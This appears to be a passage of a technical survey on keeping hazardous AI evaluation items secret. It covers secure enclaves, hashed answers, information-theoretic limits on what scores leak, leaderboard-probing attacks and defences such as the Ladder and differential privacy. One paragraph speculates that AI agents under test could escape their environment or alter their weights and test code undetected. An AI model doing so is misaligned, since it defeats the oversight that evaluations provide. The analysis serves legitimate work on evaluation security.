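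Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but part of that assurance comes from Google itself. Nothing suggests that Google tried to read the prompts, and the arrangement still protects against accidents such as prompts ending up in a training set. AVERI's decision to rely partly on Google seems reasonable for AILuminate's prompts, which contain little technical information. An institute with questions about a particular weapon would have good reason to insist on another company's cloud and an independent verification service.

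Larger models would also be harder to test in this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models and fitted on one GPU, while the largest models need many connected machines. Trask and colleagues name testing these larger models as their next step. They expect the human work to be a bigger obstacle than computing power, because lawyers have to draft agreements and engineers have to review code for each test.

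With public APIs, an automated system can flag a biology question and pass it to a reviewer. An enclave would solve this problem for hosts by hiding the questions from everyone at the company. But the developer would lose some control, because an evaluator could use the hidden run to obtain dangerous instructions from the model without the developer knowing. The parties could agree beforehand on a maximum number of questions, but the developer would still have to trust the evaluator to use them properly.

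Tests of AI agents, which may try to break out of their environment, would be harder still. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would stop at once if a model tampered with its own weights or test software, because the fingerprint would no longer match. But they also note that the chip takes fingerprints as software loads, and that an administrator with access could change the code after the report had gone out. An agent might be able to do the same without stopping the enclave. To catch this, the enclave would have to keep checking its software throughout the run, a safeguard the pilot did not test.

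### Hashmarks

Bricman's hashmarks have public questions and hashed answers, so developers can test their models on their own machines and need no host during the run.

Bricman also describes how to write such a test without giving anyone the full answer key. Several experts write questions, hash their own answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor then compares the hashes, without seeing the answers, and keeps a question if enough experts have answered it and their hashes match.

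This works only if each question has one exact answer, since changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. A question that asks for the standard name of a chemical would be suitable, but many useful questions about practical laboratory work would not. For example, two experts could give the same explanation for a failed experiment in different words.

The answer also has to be hard to guess. If a question has four options, an attacker can hash all four and see which one matches. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With the settings he suggests, one processor core can compute about one hash per minute. An attacker would need four minutes for the question with four options, but about a week for a list of 10,000 chemical names. Renting 1,000 cores would reduce that week to ten minutes. Each hash also includes the text of its question, so the attacker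 has to start again for every question.

Bricman recognises that language models make guessing easier. A model that rarely gives the right answer at the first attempt may still include it among its 100 most likely guesses, and an attacker could check these in less than two hours on a single core. This weakness grows as models improve, and the author cannot withdraw the hashes once they are public, so answers that were safe when the test appeared may be easy to find a few years later.

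Public questions can also do harm by drawing attention to a dangerous subject. Bricman suggests hiding the serious questions among many less sensitive ones. This would make attackers waste effort, but it would also make the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions were serious, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% while getting them all right.

Nobody checks the results either, so a developer can misreport its score, and outsiders can test the claim only if they can run the model. Cryptographers may eventually be able to prove that a particular model produced a particular score, but in 2023 Bricman described the tools for this as early-stage. For now, hashmarks suit developers who want to learn about their own models from questions that are safe to publish. They cannot replace a host when the questions are hazardous or when the public needs a score it can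 trust.

### What a sealed run still gives away

Enclaves and multi-party cryptography hide the questions and the weights while the model is running, but they don't limit how much the result reveals. Ben learned nothing from Anna's messages, but when they announced the sum of 12, he could subtract his own 5 and find that Anna's number was 7. Rajore and colleagues likewise say that their cryptographic method hides everything except the results of the computation.

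The parties can write limits on the result into the code they approve, for example by letting only an overall score leave the enclave. Limiting the number of runs is harder because an enclave shuts down after each test and the next one starts with an empty memory. Unless the host keeps a count somewhere else, such as in a public log, a submitter can change its model slightly, ask for another sealed run and compare the two scores.

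## Theory of what a score reveals about hidden answers and items

Every score a host returns reveals some information about its test set, so the host has to decide how many scores to return and how detailed to make them. Information theory can help by measuring that information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Counting bits gives an upper limit on what a submitter can learn from the scores, however clever the submitter is.

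### Counting the bits in a score

A model can get any number of items right from 0 to *n*, so its exact accuracy has *n* + 1 possible values. Telling that many values apart takes log₂(*n* + 1) yes-or-no questions, and the score therefore carries at most

log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

An exact score on a 322-item test, the size of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, has 323 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 323, or about 8.3, bits about the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses the same kind of count, about log *n* bits for an exact score on *n* items, in its design for a contest leaderboard.

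Suppose a test has 322 yes-or-no items. Its answer key then holds 322 bits.

| Score feedback | Possible results | Most bits per run | Fewest runs that could determine the toy key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 322 |
| Accuracy rounded to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 | 74 |
| Exact accuracy | 323 | 8.3 | 39 |
| Exact accuracy in each of ten subjects | About 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 50.5 | 7 |
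| A mark for every item | 2³²² | 322 | 1 |

The figure of 39 comes from comparing two counts. There are 2³²² possible keys. After *k* exact scores, the submitter has seen one of at most 323ᵏ possible sequences of results. If two keys would produce the same sequence, the submitter cannot tell them apart, so it needs

323ᵏ ≥ 2³²², which means *k* ≥ 322 / log₂ 323 ≈ 38.6.

It needs at least 39 scores, even if it chooses each submission in the light of the earlier results.

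The best known methods come fairly close to this floor. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, cite a classical result that the best strategy for learning a yes-or-no key needs on the order of *n*/log *n* scores, which an efficient algorithm also achieves. Bricman describes a crude method that changes one answer at a time and takes about one score per item. A host that allows several hundred exact scores should therefore assume that a determined submitter who controls the answers can learn the whole key. With fewer than 39 scores, the submitter cannot be sure of learning the whole key but can still learn part of it.

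Most scores carry less information than the maximum because they are partly predictable. Someone who guessed the toy key at random would usually score between 44% and 56%, so their score would carry only about 5.2 bits on average.

The host also has to count the information in everything else it returns. TIRA's organisers, for example, can let participants see the last 100 characters of an error message. If a submitted program can choose those characters freely from the 95 on an English keyboard, the message can carry about 657 bits, twice as much as the toy key. A score that also depends on the model's confidence can carry far more than 8.3 bits, because it has many more possible values.

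### What the submitter already knows

Submitters usually know some of the answers already. Feldman and colleagues suggest counting only the items that are still hard for the submitter as *n*, and only the answers it still considers about equally likely as options. If a submitter knows 250 of the 322 toy answers, only 72 bits are missing. An exact score on those 72 items has 73 possible values, so the floor falls from 39 scores to 12.

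More options per item slow the submitter down. With four equally likely options, the key holds 644 bits and the floor rises to 78 exact scores. Feldman and colleagues found that extra options also make it harder to inflate a score, and by more than the bit count suggests. Going from two options to ten multiplies the information in each answer by 3.3, but their worst-case bound implies that a submitter needs roughly five times as many scores for the same gain. A submitter that can rule out eight of the ten options avoids this disadvantage. A model that is already good at the subject can often do that, so the protection is weakest against the most capable models.

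### Learning the key and learning the items

A submitter can learn the key from scores only if it can choose its answer to each numbered item, for instance by changing item 17 from "no" to "yes" and leaving the rest alone. With answer upload, every submitter has that control. With host querying, a developer has it if it identifies the test questions arriving at its servers and overrides its model's answers. After a model handover, even a complete key would list only answers, such as "yes, no, no, yes", without the questions.

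The text of the items can leak in another way. After a handover, the submitted model reads every item, so its answers and its score depend on the hidden text. The score is then a statistic of that text, calculated by a model that the submitter designed.

Goldberg, Fanti and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Fraud Detectors on Private Graph Data*, showed that an average score on a hosted test can reveal a fact about a single entry. They simulated one of NIST's face recognition tests with public photographs of celebrities, and found that a malicious program's accuracy could reveal who was in the hidden collection. They correctly identified 98 of the 100 people whose photographs were there, with no false matches. They informed NIST, which has taken steps to make this harder. An error rate over millions of photographs therefore reveals little about any one person only if the software is honest.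 The simulation revealed only whether a person was in the collection, and photographs are different from exam questions.

The bit count also gives a minimum for text. English prose holds very roughly one bit per character for a reader who can predict much of each sentence from what came before. An item of 600 characters then holds about 600 bits, and a submitter would need at least

600 / log₂ 323 ≈ 72

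exact scores to learn all of it. This assumes that the submitter knows nothing about the item except that it is in English.

A host should not treat 72 as a safe number of scores. A submitter that knows the subject and the usual wording of such items has less to learn, and it may want only one sensitive detail. If it had already narrowed that detail down to 1,000 equally likely possibilities, it would need only about 10 more bits, which two exact scores could carry. With 16 possibilities, one score could be enough. These figures are upper limits, so a real submitter might learn much less, but a host can't rule out the worst case by counting runs.

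After a model handover, a host can make such leaks harder by accepting only weights in a standard format, running them with its own software, and clearing the model's memory after each item. These precautions exclude custom programs, but the submitter trained the weights and could have shaped how the model responds to particular text.

### How weak guesses add up

A submitter can distort its score long before it learns the answer key. Blum and Hardt show how with an argument based on boosting, which combines many poor predictors into a better one. Suppose a test has five yes-or-no items and a submitter sends in three sheets of guesses, each scoring 60%.

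| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | |
| Sheet A | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Sheet B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 of 5 |
| Sheet C | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 of 5 |
| Majority vote | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 4 of 5 |

The majority vote scores 80% because the three sheets made most of their mistakes on different items. With only five items, the vote would often fail, but with hundreds of items it is much more reliable. The submitter sends in *k* random sheets, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. By chance, every sheet it keeps agrees with the key slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt show that, with probability of at least two thirds, the final sheet's accuracy is at least

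1/2 + *c*√(*k*/*n*)

where *c* is a fixed positive number. For 322 items and 100 random sheets, a standard approximation puts the result at about 62%. The submitter has not read a single question, and on new items the same method of guessing would score 50%.

A yes-or-no key that is 62% correct would be of little use to an attacker, so the score becomes misleading well before the key is exposed. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a developer has little reason to inflate its score and could get a low one by having its model answer badly. But on tests such as BioTIER and AILuminate, a good score makes a product look safe, so developers have a reason to improve their scores this way.

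Rounding scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt's result still applies when the host rounds to steps of 1/√*n* or finer. For 322 items, 1/√*n* is 5.6 percentage points, so the result applies even if the host rounds to the nearest five points. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded to 0.00001, which was far too fine to make a difference.

### The cost of adaptive submissions

Many scores on one test set do little harm if the submitter chooses all its models in advance. Let a model's true accuracy be the share it would get right among all possible items of the same kind. For *k* models, the chance that any score differs from the true accuracy by more than *ε* is at most

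2*k* · exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

With 322 items, there is a 95% probability that all of 20 models' scores are within about 10 percentage points of their true accuracies. With 1,000 models, the margin is only about 13 points.

This calculation fails once the submitter makes adaptive submissions, using earlier scores to choose later models. In the boosting example, the error appeared only when the submitter used the random sheets' scores to build the final sheet. In the worst case, the error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*) instead of √(log *k*/*n*), so a hundred times as many submissions can produce ten times the error.

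*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) gives an example of heavy reuse. By 2024, the ARC Prize organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Each exact score on 100 tasks can carry up to 6.7 bits of information, so the total could have reached 67,000 bits. The real leak was probably much smaller, because most entrants were presumably trying to solve the puzzles, not extract information. But limiting each entrant's submissions would not have stopped the total from growing as new entrants arrived.

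### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, withholds scores that do not show a clear improvement. The host chooses a step *η*, such as five points, and reports the first submission's accuracy rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*. It then releases a new rounded score only when a submission beats the last released score by more than *η*. Otherwise it repeats the last released score.

Suppose four submissions score 52%, 54%, 61% and 58%, and the host reports 50%, 50%, 60% and 60%. The second submission scored higher than the first but did not exceed 55%, so the submitter does not learn that the score improved.

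This deprives the boosting method of feedback. As the best score rises, each new random sheet is less likely to beat it, so the submitter soon has nothing new to add to the vote. In Blum and Hardt's analysis, the number of new records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

Blum and Hardt also give a version in which the host does not have to choose a step. The host compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, and releases a new score only if the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. Suppose the two models' marks differ on 40 of the 322 items. The host repeats the old score if the new model gains 23 items and loses 17, but releases a new one if it gains 24 and loses 16. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic, because the usual statistics do not apply to adaptive submissions.

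The original Ladder has a formal guarantee. After *t* submissions, the chance that the reported score differs from the best true accuracy so far by more than *ε* + *η* is at most

exp(−2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) · log(4*t*/*η*) + 1).

This guarantee is very weak for a few hundred items. With 322 items, 20 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, the best step size is about 14 points, and the guaranteed margin is about 45 points. If the best model's true accuracy were 60%, a report of 15% would still be within the margin. The Ladder would normally be far more accurate than this worst case, but a host could not promise that accuracy. Reducing the margin to 10 points would require more than 28,000 items, and no host is likely to have that many expert questions on hazardous biology.

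The Ladder was also designed to keep a ranking valid, and it does not guarantee that the items stay secret. The submitter still receives a new score with each record, and a repeated score reveals that the latest submission did not improve enough. A handful of these replies could carry enough bits to leak one sensitive detail, which could be the most dangerous part of an item, even if the leaderboard stays accurate.

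The Ladder is also a poor fit for a safety assessment. A regulator wants to know how capable a particular model is, but the Ladder repeats an earlier model's score if that model did better. Its efficiency depends on having a single ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that with many separate criteria, the number of items needed can grow with √*k* instead of log *k*.

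### The Shaky Ladder

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found that a submitter could still bias the original Ladder. Someone who already knows the answers to some easy items can use them to keep making small improvements, so the host keeps releasing scores. Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to the host's test of whether a submission is a clear improvement, and to any score the host releases. The submitter then can't be sure whether a small change in its answers changed the score.

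The Shaky Ladder's noise improves the guarantee for large test sets. Ignoring some slower-growing terms, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^0.4, compared with 1/*n*^(1/3) for the original Ladder. Halving the bound takes eight times as many items with the original and 5.7 times as many with the Shaky Ladder. Four times as many would be enough if the submitter had chosen all its models in advance.

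At 322 items, the improved guarantee is still loose. With 20 submissions and a 5% chance of failure, Hardt's formula gives 33 points multiplied by a constant whose value he does not specify. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√*n*, less than the theory requires, mostly neutralised the majority vote. He measured scores from −1 to 1, so on an ordinary accuracy scale this is 1.5/√*n*, or about 8.4 points for 322 items. Adding that much noise would protect a small test but make its scores too imprecise to separate most competing models.

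### Differential privacy

Hardt's analysis draws on differential privacy, a method that NIST describes as quantifying the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. A host can apply it to test items in place of people. Consider two test sets, *S* and *S′*, that are identical except for one item. A scoring method *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every group of possible results *O*,

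Pr[*M*(*S*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*S′*) ∈ *O*].

Here *ε* is the privacy loss, not the margin of error in the earlier formulas. When *ε* is small, the host would be almost equally likely to return the same score if the item were replaced with another, so the score reveals little about that item.

Suppose a submitter considers two answers to an item equally likely, and the total privacy loss is 1. All the scores together can change the odds by a factor of at most *e* (about 2.7), so the submitter's confidence in the right answer can rise from 50% to at most 73%. The guarantee covers the item's text as well as its answer, and it holds however much the submitter already knows. The bit count gives no such guarantee, because a single score may reveal the last few bits the submitter is missing.

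The Laplace mechanism, which Goldberg and colleagues describe, is the usual way to provide this guarantee. The host adds a random number to the score, drawn from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away on both sides. The scale of the noise is Δ/*ε*, where Δ is the most that replacing one item can change the score. If each item affects only its own mark, Δ is 1/*n*.

Privacy losses add up across scores. A host that wants a total loss of 1 over 20 scores can allow 1/20, or 0.05, for each. With 322 items, the scale of the noise is

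(1/322) / 0.05 ≈ 0.062.

The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale, which gives 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points. About one score in 20 would be wrong by more than 18 points. If a model got 60% right, the host might well report 50% or 70%.

The number of scores makes a large difference:

| Scores sharing a total privacy loss of 1 | Standard deviation of the noise on 322 items |
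|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points |
| 4 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 8.8 points |
| 100 | 43.9 points |

For comparison, a model with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points on 322 items, because its score would vary across sets of similar items. With four scores, the noise is smaller than this standard error. With 20, it is more than three times as large, and with 100, the scores would be useless. To keep the noise at 2 points over 20 scores, the host would need about 1,400 items.

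Noise protects a test set only if the host limits the number of scores it returns. A submitter who sent in the same model 20 times could average the scores and reduce the noise from 8.8 points to about 2. The calculation for 20 scores already allows for this, but a host that kept returning scores would gradually reveal the exact score. Other privacy methods can fail much faster. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes some that leak nothing when run once but give no meaningful protection when run several times. A host therefore can't assume that a series of runs is safe because it approved each one separately.

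Related items weaken the guarantee further. According to course notes from OpenDP, a project that develops differential privacy software, a privacy loss of *ε* for one individual becomes *kε* for a group of *k*. If five items depend on the same hazardous detail, a total loss of 1 per item becomes 5 for that detail. The scores could then raise the submitter's confidence in one of two possibilities from 50% to more than 99%. A host would have to find such groups before setting the noise. Specialist tests probably contain many, because experts tend to ask about the same critical steps in different ways.

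The calculation also fails if one item can change the marks on others. Goldberg and colleagues found this problem in fraud detectors for networks of accounts, where changing one account's connections can affect the program's verdict on every other account. Such a change could shift the accuracy measure across its full range, and the noise had to be so large that it obscured the result. A language model that reads several test items in one session could cause the same problem, because an early item may influence later answers. To rely on the guarantee, the host has to clear the model's memory after each item, which keeps Δ at 1/*n*.

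Noise protects only what the host releases, not items on a stolen disk, in a developer's server logs or in a model's stored outputs.

### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it limits | Effect with 322 items | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission budget | Total information released | 4 exact scores carry at most 33 bits, and 20 carry at most 167 | One sensitive detail may fit into one or two scores |
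| Rounding | Information in each score | Steps of 5 points cut the maximum from 8.3 bits to 4.4 | Boosting still works unless the steps are coarser |
| Pass-or-fail threshold | Information in each score | At most 1 bit per run | The public cannot tell a narrow pass from an easy one |
| Ladder | Feedback on small changes | Guaranteed margin of about 45 points after 20 submissions | Gives weaker models no score of their own and does not promise secrecy |
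| Laplace noise | What all the scores reveal about any one item | Standard deviation of 1.8 points for 4 scores and 8.8 for 20 | Too inaccurate for many scores, and weaker for related items |
| Fresh items | The usefulness of earlier scores | Two sets of 161 raise the standard error at 70% accuracy from 2.6 to 3.6 points | Cannot make a leaked hazardous item safe again |
| Identity checks | Extra budgets through extra accounts | Stop a submitter with five accounts from turning 20 scores into 100 | Separate organisations can still share their results |

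The limit on submissions matters most, because several of the other defences depend on it. Under NIST's limit of about four a year, a submitter would need almost ten years to collect the 39 exact scores that could determine the toy key. The limit protects the whole key much better than it protects a single detail.

Rounding scores or reporting only pass or fail makes the budget last longer and requires no extra computing. These methods are more useful to a regulator who only needs to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold than to researchers who want to track gradual progress.

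A budget for each submitter works only if the host knows who its submitters are. Blum and Hardt's simplest leaderboard runs a separate Ladder for every team, which assumes that nobody enters under several names. They also describe a version that doesn't need this assumption, with one Ladder for each position in the ranking. The host of a hazardous test would need identity checks anyway, to keep attackers from using its scores. It could also set one budget for all submitters together, but a few companies that submit often could use up everyone else's runs.

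Writing new items is the most reliable way to make old scores useless for predicting new ones, but few experts can write hazardous items, and each new item must be kept secret. Splitting an existing set in half takes less work, but it makes each score less precise and leaves the total risk from a theft unchanged.

Adding noise to the scores on a small test is practical only if the host releases very few of them. Four scores on 322 items can share a total privacy loss of 1 and remain accurate enough to use. But that limit of four applies for the whole life of the items, and if the host publishes its results, it covers all submitters' scores together. SecureBio's dashboard carries less risk than an open portal, because SecureBio chooses the models and most of their developers were not trying to extract its questions, but the formal guarantee does not take this into account. A public leaderboard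 with 120 scores, a total privacy loss of 1 and noise of 2 points would need about 8,500 items.

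## Experiments and contest records on probing a leaderboard

Information theory limits what scores could reveal, but it does not show how much a submitter can extract in practice. Researchers have tested this by attacking simulated leaderboards and, in one case, a real contest, and the attacks worked well. Others have examined whether heavy use made the scores in ordinary contests misleading, and in most contests it did not.

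### Climbing with accuracy scores

Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the majority-vote attack on a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items. When a random answer sheet scored below 50%, the submitter flipped its answers instead of discarding it. The submitter's score rose from 50% to 80% within about 1,000 submissions. By a standard approximation, 20 submissions would have raised it to only about 54%.

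Showing ranks instead of scores would not solve the problem. Zheng explains how someone with two accounts could reach a perfect score by watching which account ranked higher, as long as the ranking reflected every small difference. The Ladder, which releases a new score only after a clear improvement, withstood the majority-vote attack, but the version without a fixed step failed against an attack that changed a few answers at a time. Extra accounts also weaken the Ladder. Zheng's upper limit on its error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts could double it. If every submission came from a new account, the Ladder would protect no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

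Raising a score through repeated submissions is much harder on a large test with many possible answers. Feldman and colleagues simulated an attack on ImageNet, an image recognition test with 50,000 photographs and 1,000 possible labels. They started with a model that was right 75.1% of the time. After 5,200 submissions, their best attack had raised its score by 3 points, or about 1,500 photographs. This attack kept the model's answers for the 40,000 photographs on which the model was most confident, and chose between its top two guesses for the rest. Without these shortcuts, the gain was only 0.42 points. Scores would be easier to raise this way on a hazardous test with a few hundred items and a handful of plausible answers to each.

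### Recovering an answer key from finer scores

Some contests score confidence as well as correctness. Under log-loss, a common measure, submitters give a probability for each possible answer. The penalty increases as the probability they assign to the correct answer decreases.

Log-loss can reveal much more than accuracy. Accuracy weights every item equally, so a score of 142 out of 200 shows how many answers were right but not which ones. Under log-loss, the submitter's probabilities determine how much each item can add to the total, so the total can reveal particular answers.

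Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, used leaderboard scores to recover test labels in a real Kaggle contest. Competitors had to sort cervical cancer screening images into three categories. In the first stage, Kaggle returned an exact log-loss score over all 512 test images, up to five times a day. Whitehill recovered all 512 labels in 98 rounds without training a model, and came fourth out of 848. Kaggle based the final ranking on a larger set of images, three-quarters of them new to the leaderboard, and Whitehill dropped to 225th.

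Most of these submissions revealed six labels, or about 9.5 bits. An exact accuracy score on 512 items can carry 9.0 bits, so the attack used only slightly more information than an accuracy score could have provided. Its main advantage was that the labels were easy to work out from the scores.

*On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proved that a single log-loss score could reveal any number of yes-or-no labels if the host reported it with unlimited precision. Real hosts round their scores, and ordinary computers cannot handle numbers that precise, so a practical attack takes more submissions.

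Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, tested a practical version of the attack on four real datasets with between 306 and 25,000 labels. They recovered every label, using one log-loss score for every five labels, and the largest dataset took only about 53 milliseconds of computing. They did not try to minimise the number of scores. The smallest dataset took about 62, while the bit count gives a minimum of 38 for exact accuracy scores. The experiments therefore show that labels are easy to recover from log-loss scores, but not that this takes fewer scores than accuracy would in principle.

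Random noise did not stop the attack either. On simulated labels, Aggarwal and colleagues added noise ranging from about 1% of the score to the size of the score itself. They still recovered every label by using more submissions, though the attacker had to know the maximum size of the noise. Noise that protects accuracy may be far too weak for log-loss. If a host accepts probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁵, a single item can change the average log-loss by up to 34.5/*n*, compared with 1/*n* for accuracy.

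Another common measure, AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with 55 "yes" items and 45 "no" items. A submitter who knows these totals and gets an AUC of 0.985 can be certain of 24 of the 100 labels from that one score. But this attack requires a model that is already very good, and it leaves the other 76 uncertain. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, a later attack by Whitehill recovers every label with at most two AUC scores per label.

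Reporting several measures together makes the hidden labels easier to recover. Aggarwal and colleagues give a three-item example in which the labels can be worked out from log-loss and AUC together, but not from either alone. By their rough count, a host that returned both measures to 15 digits could reveal 90 yes-or-no labels per reply, so four replies might be enough to reveal an answer key of 322 labels.

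The simplest defence is to report accuracy or a broad grade instead. Aggarwal and colleagues also suggest changing some labels at random before scoring, or scoring each submission on a random selection of items. The selection should change each time, because Whitehill showed in simulation that an attacker can cope with a hidden selection that stays fixed. He advises basing the final result only on items for which the host has never returned a score.

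### Labels, but not questions

All these attacks recovered answers, but no published experiment appears to have reconstructed the text of a hidden item from scores alone. The closest results only confirm a guess, such as that a particular person's photograph was in the simulated NIST collection.

This is only weak evidence that hidden text is safe. Kaggle's competitors already had the test images, so they had no reason to reconstruct them. Someone who wanted the text of a hazardous item would have to design a model whose score depended on that text, which is a different and probably harder task. Until researchers try it, a host can rely only on the theoretical limits.

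### Feedback on several criteria

The experiments so far involved a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi studied leaderboards with several criteria, such as separate scores for reasoning and translation. Users may give the criteria different weights, and each set of weights can produce a different winner.

Their main theorem concerns the number of items a test needs to keep the best score accurate under every set of weights, however cleverly the submitter adapts. Let *k* be the number of submissions and *d* the number of criteria. In the worst case, the number of items grows in proportion to

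- log *k*, if *d* stays fixed, and
- √*k*, if *d* is at least *C* · log *k*, where *C* is a constant.

Allouah and Duchi call this change a phase transition. If the number of submissions rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, log *k* doubles, while √*k* grows about 32-fold. Between the two cases, the number of items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. The theorem does not give the value of *C*, so a host with ten hazard domains cannot use it to tell which case applies.

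Adding criteria can reveal more about the hidden items to submitters, because more submissions can count as the best and the host releases information about each one. Suppose three models have error rates of 10%, 40% and 90% in virology, and 90%, 40% and 10% in chemistry. With equal weights, the second model beats the first and the third sets no record, so the Ladder would release nothing new about the third. But if a user cares only about chemistry, the third model is the best, and the host has to reveal that. The theorem still applies if the host only names the best model and gives no score.

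Allouah and Duchi then tested an attack on stored results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two models that tended to fail on different questions and built many "routers". Each router is a rule that sends every question to one model or the other at random. They already had both models' results on every question, so they could score a router without running either model.

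They kept some questions for choosing the two models and divided the rest into a reused part, which supplied the leaderboard scores, and a held-out part. The simulated submitter sent the same routers to two leaderboards. The first released an overall score only when a router set a new record. The second released a router's scores on all criteria, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The submitter then combined the promising routers into a final router that used majority vote.

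A false winner is a final router that came first against the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials for each benchmark, dividing the questions differently each time.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners with several criteria | False winners with a single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
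| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never came first on the held-out questions, so none of its wins on the reused questions carried over. On HELM Capabilities with several criteria, its average rank was 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones.

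The reason the two leaderboards differed is clearest on HELM Lite. The leaderboard with several criteria released scores for about 13,000 random routers per trial, while the one with a single score released only about two in total across all 250 trials, so the submitter had almost nothing to combine.

A single score did not always give good protection, as the range from 0.8% to 76% shows. LiveBench had the most false winners on a single score, even though the submitter had the smallest budget there. With only 204 reused questions, it was also the closest of the four in size to a typical hazardous test.

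On HELM Capabilities, releasing scores only after an improvement of at least half a point cut false winners to 66.8% with several criteria and 8.4% with a single score. Larger minimums reduced them further but can also hide real progress.

A submitter can use this attack without reading the questions. A router only has to treat each question consistently, so the attack could also work after the submitter hands over the model. Accepting only weights in a standard format would make the attack harder, because it would rule out programs that switch between models.

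### Publishing scores by hazard domain

Hosts of hazardous tests have good reason to report each domain separately, because an overall average can hide one dangerous skill. But domain scores give submitters more feedback, and they are less precise because each covers fewer items. If a test with 322 items had ten equal domains, a model with a true accuracy of 70% in each would have domain scores with a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

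AILuminate's category grades carry little of this risk, because they are broad and nobody could easily arrange thousands of official tests. A host that took submissions through an automatic portal and returned exact domain scores would be much more exposed to it.

Allouah and Duchi found that comparing models on one criterion at a time is much safer in theory than allowing any mixture of criteria. If each new record has to beat the last by at least five points, there can be at most 21 records on a single score and 201 across ten separate domains. If any mixture is allowed, the possible number of records grows exponentially with the number of domains. To benefit from this, a host would have to publish only the best score in each domain, because readers could calculate any mixture if they had every model's domain scores.

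A host could instead give the domain scores to a regulator and publish only an overall grade. It could also show the developer domain scores only for the version it plans to release, so that the developer cannot use them to guide trial submissions. Before announcing that one model leads in a domain, the host could check the result on reserve items.

### The record of ordinary contests

Kaggle's past contests provide a natural test for overfitting. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, Kaggle calculates live scores on one part of the hidden data and keeps the scores on the rest secret until the contest ends. If competitors had overfitted to the live scores, their models should have done worse on the second part.

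In 2019 Roelofs and colleagues made this comparison for more than 100 contests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that the live ranking also predicted the final ranking well, even in contests with thousands of teams.

ImageNet's rankings also remained reliable after heavy reuse of its test set. Researchers had reported hundreds of results on that set, and probably made thousands of other runs, before Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the same method. The models' accuracy changed on the new photographs, but their order stayed largely the same. If years of reuse had ranked many models above better ones, the order should have changed more.

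Even automated tuning often does little harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined programs that try many settings for a model and keep the best-scoring ones. It found no sign of tuning too closely to the scoring data in about 60% of runs.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compared teams' public rankings in a contest for AI agents with their rankings on hidden tasks. In the planning track, the correlation was 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the execution track, it was −0.13, so the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The reported significance levels imply only about eleven teams per track. The result also does not prove that repeated submissions caused the mismatch, because differences between the public and hidden tasks could have had the same effect.

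In 2015 a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu used extra accounts to make more submissions to ImageNet's test server than its organisers allowed. Whitehill warned that year that competitors could use such extra scores to tune their models to the test set. Such tuning is a milder problem than recovering the answer key, but the Baidu case shows that even a well-known company may evade a submission limit if the host does not check who is behind each account.

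### Why the attacks and the contests differ

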